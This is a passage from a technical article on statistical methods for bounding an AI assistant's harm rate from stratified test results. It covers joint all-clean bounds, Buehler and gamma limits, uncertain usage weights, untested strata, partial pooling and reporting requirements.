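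Two-phase grading can easily provide such a bound if the caught and missed harms are bounded separately. In the English stratum, suppose people confirm nine harms among the flagged responses and find none among the 15,050 unflagged ones they check. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each part, caught harms are below 85 per million responses and missed harms are below 245, so the English harm rate is below 330 per million, or about 1 in 3,000. Three quarters of that bound comes from the allowance for missed harms. If people had graded the same number of randomly chosen English responses and found one harmful, the bound would have been 311 per million. Using the model to flag responses makes the estimate much more precise, but the bound will fall only with more human checks of unflagged responses or proof that the model misses very little.

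## Combining strata into one bound

After the tester has graded results for every stratum, the developer wants one upper limit on the harm rate over all use. The textbook method adds 1.645 standard errors to the weighted estimate. If no stratum has a failure, the variance formula gives a standard error of zero, so the upper limit is also zero.

The method is also unreliable when only some strata are free of failures. Suppose the assistant's developer runs 10,000 tests in each language stratum and finds no harmful responses in English, one in the other well-resourced languages and ten in the low-resource ones. The estimate is 0.000065 and the upper limit is 0.000101, slightly below the true rate of 0.000105. At this sample size, the limit falls below the true rate in 35% of repetitions instead of the intended 5%, and in all of those repetitions the English tests find no failures.

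Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a rare disease is. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) cites simulations in which 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate less than 85% of the time when that rate was below 2%. Some alternatives calculate an effective sample size from the estimated variance, but use the total number of tests when that variance is zero. For the assistant, 30,000 clean tests would therefore give a limit of 1 in 10,000 however the developer had divided them, even if only a handful were in English.

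### Adding up separate bounds

A safe alternative is to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in each stratum and average the bounds, weighted by usage. The Bonferroni correction allows each of the three bounds a 1 in 60 chance of error, so if 10,000 tests in each stratum produce no failures, each bound is 4.1 in 10,000. The usage weights add up to 1, so the combined bound is also 4.1 in 10,000.

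This bound is loose because it sets every stratum's harm rate to its upper limit at once. If all three harm rates really were 4.1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 clean tests would be 1 in 60 × 60 × 60, or 1 in 216,000. A valid 95% bound only has to allow for rates that give that result at least a 5% chance.

The bound gets looser as the number of strata grows. If the developer divides 30,000 clean tests among ten strata in proportion to use, the corrected sum is 17.7 in 10,000. Treating the same tests as one random sample would give 1 in 10,000.

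### The bound when every test is clean

A tighter bound comes from considering all the strata together. If the harm rates are $p_1, \dots, p_H$, the chance that every test is clean is

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H}(1-p_h)^{n_h} \le e^{-\sum_h n_h p_h}$$

This chance is at least 5% only if the expected number of failures, $\sum_h n_h p_h$, is at most $\ln 20$, or about 3.

The remaining task is to find the largest weighted average harm rate that three expected failures allow. Each expected failure in stratum $h$ adds $1/n_h$ to that stratum's harm rate and therefore $W_h/n_h$ to the average. The worst case puts all three in the stratum where $W_h/n_h$ is largest, which gives

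$$\text{upper bound} \approx 3 \times \max_h \frac{W_h}{n_h}$$

The formula needs at least three tests in that stratum, since a harm rate cannot exceed 1.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) derives this result for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers test such software on several kinds of simulated emergencies, but the mix in the tests may differ from the mix a real reactor faces.

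The table applies both methods to the assistant, assuming that all 30,000 tests are clean.

| Allocation | English tests | Joint bound, per 10,000 | Corrected sum, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 24,000 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Neyman | 19,420 | 1.23 | 3.3 |
| Equal | 10,000 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Minimax | 1,305 | 18.4 | 27.5 |

English has the largest $W_h/n_h$ in the last three rows, so the number of English tests determines the joint bound there. Under proportional allocation, $W_h/n_h$ is the same in every stratum, which gives the lowest bound possible with 30,000 tests. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate but raises the clean-run bound by 23%.

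Bishop and Povyakalo explain the effect of a mismatched sample in terms of "relevant" tests. Under equal allocation, the largest sample the developer could assemble with the same mix as real use has 12,500 tests: 10,000 in English, 1,875 in the other well-resourced languages and 625 in the low-resource ones. The overall bound of 2.4 in 10,000 is the same as 12,500 clean tests would give. The other 17,500 tests do not tighten it, but they do tighten the separate bounds for the two smaller strata.

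The proportional bound is slightly below the assistant's true harm rate of 1.05 in 10,000, but all 30,000 tests would be clean in only 4.3% of repetitions.

### Buehler's method when some tests fail

In 1957, the statistician Robert Buehler showed how to extend this reasoning to results that include failures. The tester follows three steps.

1. Before testing, choose a statistic that ranks every possible result from best to worst, such as the weighted estimate of the harm rate.
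2. For each possible set of stratum harm rates, calculate the chance of a result that ranks at least as well as the observed one.
3. Keep the sets for which this chance is at least 5%. The upper bound is the largest weighted average among them.

The bound is too low only if the tester discarded the true set of rates. That happens only when the result is so good that, under the true rates, a result at least as good had less than a 5% chance, which occurs in at most 5% of repetitions. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) also proves that no valid bound that respects the same ranking is tighter.

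Li gives the example of a machine that works only if both of its parts work. One part has passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. At 90% confidence, Buehler's method gives a lower bound of 68% on the probability that the machine works, whereas multiplying separate Bonferroni limits for the parts gives only 42%.

Under proportional allocation, every failure adds the same amount to the weighted estimate, so the ranking of outcomes depends only on the total number of failures. For rare harms, Buehler's bound then nearly equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for one random sample. Three failures in 30,000 tests give an upper limit of 2.6 in 10,000, whichever strata the failures come from.

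Under equal allocation, the strata affect the bound. Suppose 10,000 tests in each stratum produce one failure in English, one in the other well-resourced languages and ten in the low-resource languages. If all harm were in English, the largest average that leaves a 5% chance of a result at least this good would be 3.8 in 10,000. But the worst case also includes about nine expected failures in the low-resource languages. These raise the average but hardly reduce the chance of a good result, because each counts for little in the ranking. The correct bound is therefore 4.2 in 10,000.

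An incomplete computer search can give a bound that is too low, the same mistake as stopping at 3.8, because each set of rates it finds shows only that the bound must be at least that high. Li avoids this by dividing the possible rates into regions and ruling out a region only after proving that no set of rates inside it could raise the bound.

A poor ranking makes the bound loose but still valid. If the developer had ranked results by the raw number of failures, the 12 failures above would count the same as 12 failures in English, and the bound would be 15.6 in 10,000. The developer must not try several rankings and publish the lowest bound, since each ranking has its own 5% chance of error. *Letter to the Editor* (2012) notes that a ranking based on approximate confidence limits can change with the confidence level, so a 99% limit may be lower than a 95% limit from the same data. Ranking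 by the weighted estimate avoids this.

### Gamma intervals for weighted rates

Searching all possible rates takes a lot of computation when there are many strata. In 1997, Michael Fay and Eric Feuer published a formula that avoids the search. They designed it for age-adjusted death rates, which are calculated by weighting each age group, just as strata are weighted by use.

For a single count of $x$ rare events, the exact upper limit on the expected count is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean and variance $x+1$. The extra 1 is needed because counts come in whole numbers. A weighted sum of counts has no such exact limit, so Fay and Feuer use a gamma distribution with a matching mean and variance. With $x_h$ failures in stratum $h$, let

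$$y = \sum_h \frac{W_h}{n_h}x_h, \qquad v = \sum_h \left(\frac{W_h}{n_h}\right)^2 x_h, \qquad \kappa = \max_h \frac{W_h}{n_h}$$

The upper limit is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean $y+\kappa$ and variance $v+\kappa^2$. Adding $\kappa$ amounts to adding one failure in the stratum where it would raise the estimate most. When there are no failures, the limit is $3\kappa$, the same as the all-clean bound.

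The table compares the methods for 10,000 tests per stratum. All limits are per 10,000 responses, and the true rate is 1.05.

| Method | No failures | 1, 1 and 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate plus 1.645 standard errors | 0 | 2.8 |
| Corrected sum of separate bounds | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Buehler, ranked by weighted estimate | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Gamma | 2.4 | 4.4 |

No one has proved that the gamma limit always holds. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* (Talih, Anderson and Parker, 2022) reports that it has held in every simulation so far. The paper compares the gamma limit with three narrower variants on sparse US county data, and all three sometimes covered the true rate less than 95% of the time.

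One variant, by Tiwari and colleagues, adds an average failure instead of the most damaging one. After 10,000 clean tests in each of the assistant's strata, it gives a limit of 1.28 in 10,000, about half the valid bound. If all harm were in English, at a rate of 1.7 in 10,000, the overall rate would be 1.36 in 10,000, which is above that limit. All the tests would still be clean 18% of the time. The variants are risky when $W_h/n_h$ differs a lot between strata, as it does here.

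Bayer and colleagues extend the gamma method to imperfect tests. They draw many random values of the flag rate from the gamma distribution, and of the test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from similar distributions. They then correct each flag rate for the test's errors and take a high percentile of the corrected rates. Suppose the grader flags none of 30,000 proportionally allocated responses and catches all 20 planted ones. This method gives a limit of 1 in 9,500, whereas splitting the 5% error between the two uncertainties gave 1 in 6,800. The guarantee again comes from simulations rather than a proof.

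### Uncertain weights

All these bounds treat the usage weights as known. If a stratum's weight could be as high as $W_h + \Delta_h$, the developer can use that value in the all-clean formula.

Suppose low-resource languages could make up anywhere up to 10% of use. Under proportional allocation, with 1,500 tests in that stratum, the bound doubles from 1 in 10,000 at a 5% share to 2 in 10,000 at 10%. If the developer had instead set a minimum of 2,995 tests for the stratum and divided the rest in proportion to use, the bound would be 1.05 in 10,000 at either share. The extra tests protect the bound against a change in the mix of users, while raising it only slightly at a 5% share.

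The bound is most sensitive to errors in the weights of small strata, because a modest absolute error can multiply a small weight. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests and five kinds of demand, the rarest of which makes up 0.2% of use and gets six tests. The 95% bound is 1 in 1,000. If the rarest kind actually makes up 10.2% of use, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000. For the same case, an older formula by Ehrenberger, which uses the sum of $W_h^2/n_h$ instead of the maximum of $W_h/n_h$, gives only about 6 in 1,000. Like the variance formula it resembles, the sum understates the danger from a stratum with few tests.

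Adding 300 tests to the rarest kind would keep the worst-case bound within 2.3 times the original for any 10-point error in a single weight. Adding 300 to each of the five kinds, which is 50% more tests overall, would keep the bound at 1 in 1,000.

Sampling error in the weights usually matters much less. If the developer estimates the assistant's weights from 100,000 random messages, it can allow a 1% chance of error for the weights and 4% for the tests. The proportional bound then rises from 1.0 to 1.1 in 10,000, mostly because of the stricter allowance for the tests. An outdated or incomplete log can cause a much larger error.

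### Strata that nobody tested

An untested stratum adds its whole weight to the bound, because its harm rate could be 100% without reducing the chance of a clean result. Suppose 1% of the assistant's use comes from business customers whose conversations the developer is not allowed to store. After 30,000 clean tests on the other 99%, the bound for all use is about 1 in 99, roughly a hundred times the bound for the tested part.

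Nobody believes every response to those customers is harmful, but a tighter bound needs an assumption that the tests do not support. If the developer assumes that the unseen use is no riskier than the riskiest tested stratum, whichever that is, the worst case adds the missing 1% to the weight of the low-resource languages. The bound becomes 3 × 0.06/1,500, or 1.2 in 10,000. The assumption lowers the bound about eightyfold, so a reader who doubts the assumption has no reason to accept the new bound.

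A developer can also publish how high the harm rate in the unseen traffic could be before the overall limit becomes too high. The rate in the unseen 1% must be below about 1 in 100 for the overall limit to stay below 2 in 10,000. A customer who knows that part of the traffic can judge whether a rate that low is plausible.

Even a few tests are much better than none. If the business customers agreed to share a random sample of their conversations, 300 clean tests would bring the bound for all use back to 1 in 10,000, since 0.01/300 is the same ratio as in the other strata. For a claim about the average, getting access to a missing stratum would help the developer more than running thousands more tests in English.

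### Partial pooling

The joint bounds make no assumption about how the strata resemble one another, which keeps them valid but does not improve the estimate for a language with only 50 tests. Partial pooling estimates such a stratum partly from its own results and partly from the other strata. Survey statisticians call this small-area estimation. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (2026) defines a small area as a group whose sample is too small for a reliable estimate, or that has no sample at all.

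Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the standard model in 1979. It combines a stratum's observed rate $\hat p_h$ with a prediction $m_h$ based on the other strata:

$$\tilde p_h = \gamma_h\,\hat p_h + (1-\gamma_h)\,m_h, \qquad \gamma_h = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_h}$$

Here $d_h$ is the sampling variance of the observed rate, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true rates around their predictions. A stratum with many tests has a small $d_h$, so its estimate stays close to its observed rate.

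Suppose a tester sends difficult prompts in ten low-resource languages. The average failure rate is 20%, and the true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.0025. In one language, 16 of 50 responses fail, a rate of 32%. With 50 tests and a failure rate near 20%, $d_h$ is about 0.0032 and $\gamma_h$ is 0.44. The pooled estimate is 0.44 × 32% + 0.56 × 20%, or about 25%. With 1,000 tests and the same observed rate, the pooled estimate would be about 31%.

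Pooling towards a common average assumes that the strata are exchangeable, meaning that the tester had no reason before the tests to expect a higher rate in one than in another. Ten similar languages may meet this assumption, but English and the low-resource languages do not. Suppose a statistical model fitted mainly to well-resourced languages has a prior mean harm rate of 1 in 10,000, weighted as heavily as 10,000 tests. If the low-resource languages then have two failures in 1,500 tests, the pooled estimate is (2 + 1)/(1,500 + 10,000), or 2.6 in 10,000. Their true rate is 10 in 10,000, so pooling has hidden most of the difference between them and the well-resourced languages.

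The usual remedy is to improve Fay and Herriot's prediction $m_h$ by letting it depend on known features of the stratum, such as how much text exists in the language. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured how much a better prediction matters. They estimated the accuracy of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, on 34 types of task, using about 27 labels for each. They knew the answer to every question in the pool, so they could check their estimates against the true accuracy.

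Separate estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pooling them towards a common average barely helped. The Fay–Herriot model reduced the error to 6.7 points when it used earlier models' results to predict each task's accuracy. The best version also adjusted for the difficulty of the sampled questions and pooled most strongly within groups of related tasks, which reduced the error to 5.9 points. Averaged over all 34 tasks, its 95% intervals covered the truth about as often as they should. Unusual strata are the most important to find in a safety test, but an unusual task could have much lower coverage without noticeably changing this average.

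Other AI evaluations use similar models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) provides a general framework for results with nested groups, such as repeated runs within tasks. *DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to separate the effects of language, model and benchmark, because many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners, fitted its five tasks both separately and with partial pooling, then chose the pooled model by cross-validation. That check needs both successes and failures, so it can't help choose between models when a safety test has no failures.

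### Why the prior takes over when every count is zero

A hierarchical model learns from the data how large the harm rates are and how much they vary. If every count is zero, the fit keeps improving as the mean rate approaches zero. Suppose the rates in three strata follow an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, and each stratum has 10,000 tests. The chance that all 30,000 are clean is 12.5% if $\mu$ is 1 in 10,000, 75% if it is 1 in 100,000 and 97% if it is 1 in a million. The best-fitting value of $\mu$ is therefore zero. A tester who uses it will report no harm and no uncertainty, which is the same failure as with the variance formula.

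A full Bayesian analysis avoids this by starting from a prior, but the result then depends heavily on that prior. For a single rate, an exponential prior with a mean of 1 in 100,000 has the same effect as 100,000 extra tests with no failures. Combined with 30,000 real tests that also had no failures, it gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 43,000. With a prior mean of 1 in 1,000, the same tests give a limit of 1 in 10,300.

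A flat prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely, also affects the limit. After 30,000 proportionally allocated clean tests, the 95% limit on the overall rate is 1.0 in 10,000 if the developer treats all use as one stratum. With an independent flat prior for each stratum, the limit is 2.1 in 10,000 for three strata and 5.2 in 10,000 for ten. The limit rises even though the tests are the same, because each additional flat prior makes a high overall rate seem more likely before any testing.

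Conservative Bayesian inference, as used in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), requires the assessor to state only how confident they are that the failure rate meets a goal. The method then finds the prior that fits this belief and gives the least confidence in the final claim. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the assistant's harm rate is below 1 in 100,000. After 30,000 independent clean tests, even the least favourable prior leaves them 94% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who began with 10% confidence in the goal could end up just 62% confident.

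Partial pooling is most useful for estimating failure rates in individual strata when failures are common enough to show how the strata differ. For a claim based on a run with no failures, the joint bound is easier to defend because it needs no prior.

### What a report must state

Other people can recompute a combined bound only if the developer publishes its ingredients:

1. the target population, the period, the unit and the definition of harm;
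2. the sampling frame and the estimated share of use that it leaves out;
3. the definition of each stratum, the rule for assigning cases to it and the date on which the developer fixed both;
4. each stratum's usage weight, with its source, the unit counted and a plausible range;
5. the number of prompts, responses per prompt and harmful responses in each stratum;
6. how the tester selected the prompts, including any unequal inclusion probabilities;
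7. every pilot, repeated run and stopping rule;
8. the grader's version and, for each stratum, the results of human checks on flagged and unflagged responses;
9. the method, the confidence level, whether the limit is one-sided, and the ranking if the method needs one;
10. any assumption about untested use and any prior, along with the limit that would hold without them.

Dates let readers check that the developer did not choose the period or the strata to suit the results. For their deployment simulations, Williams and colleagues specified in advance that they would measure GPT-5.4's real rates from 7 to 21 days after its release.

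The selection method matters because a biased sample cannot be detected from its labels alone. Kawano and colleagues simulated a test that was about twice as likely to pick a response if users had rejected it, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

Customers can also use the counts for each stratum to calculate bounds for their own use. Suppose a company's users write half of their prompts in low-resource languages. If the developer reports 30,000 clean tests, allocated in proportion to use, with 1,500 in low-resource languages, the company's limit is 3 × 0.5/1,500, or 1 in 1,000, ten times the published figure. If the developer had instead run 10,000 clean tests in each stratum, the published limit would have been higher, at 2.4 in 10,000, but the company's own limit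 would have been lower, at 1.5 in 10,000. The company could not have worked out from the published limits alone which set of tests gave it the lower limit.
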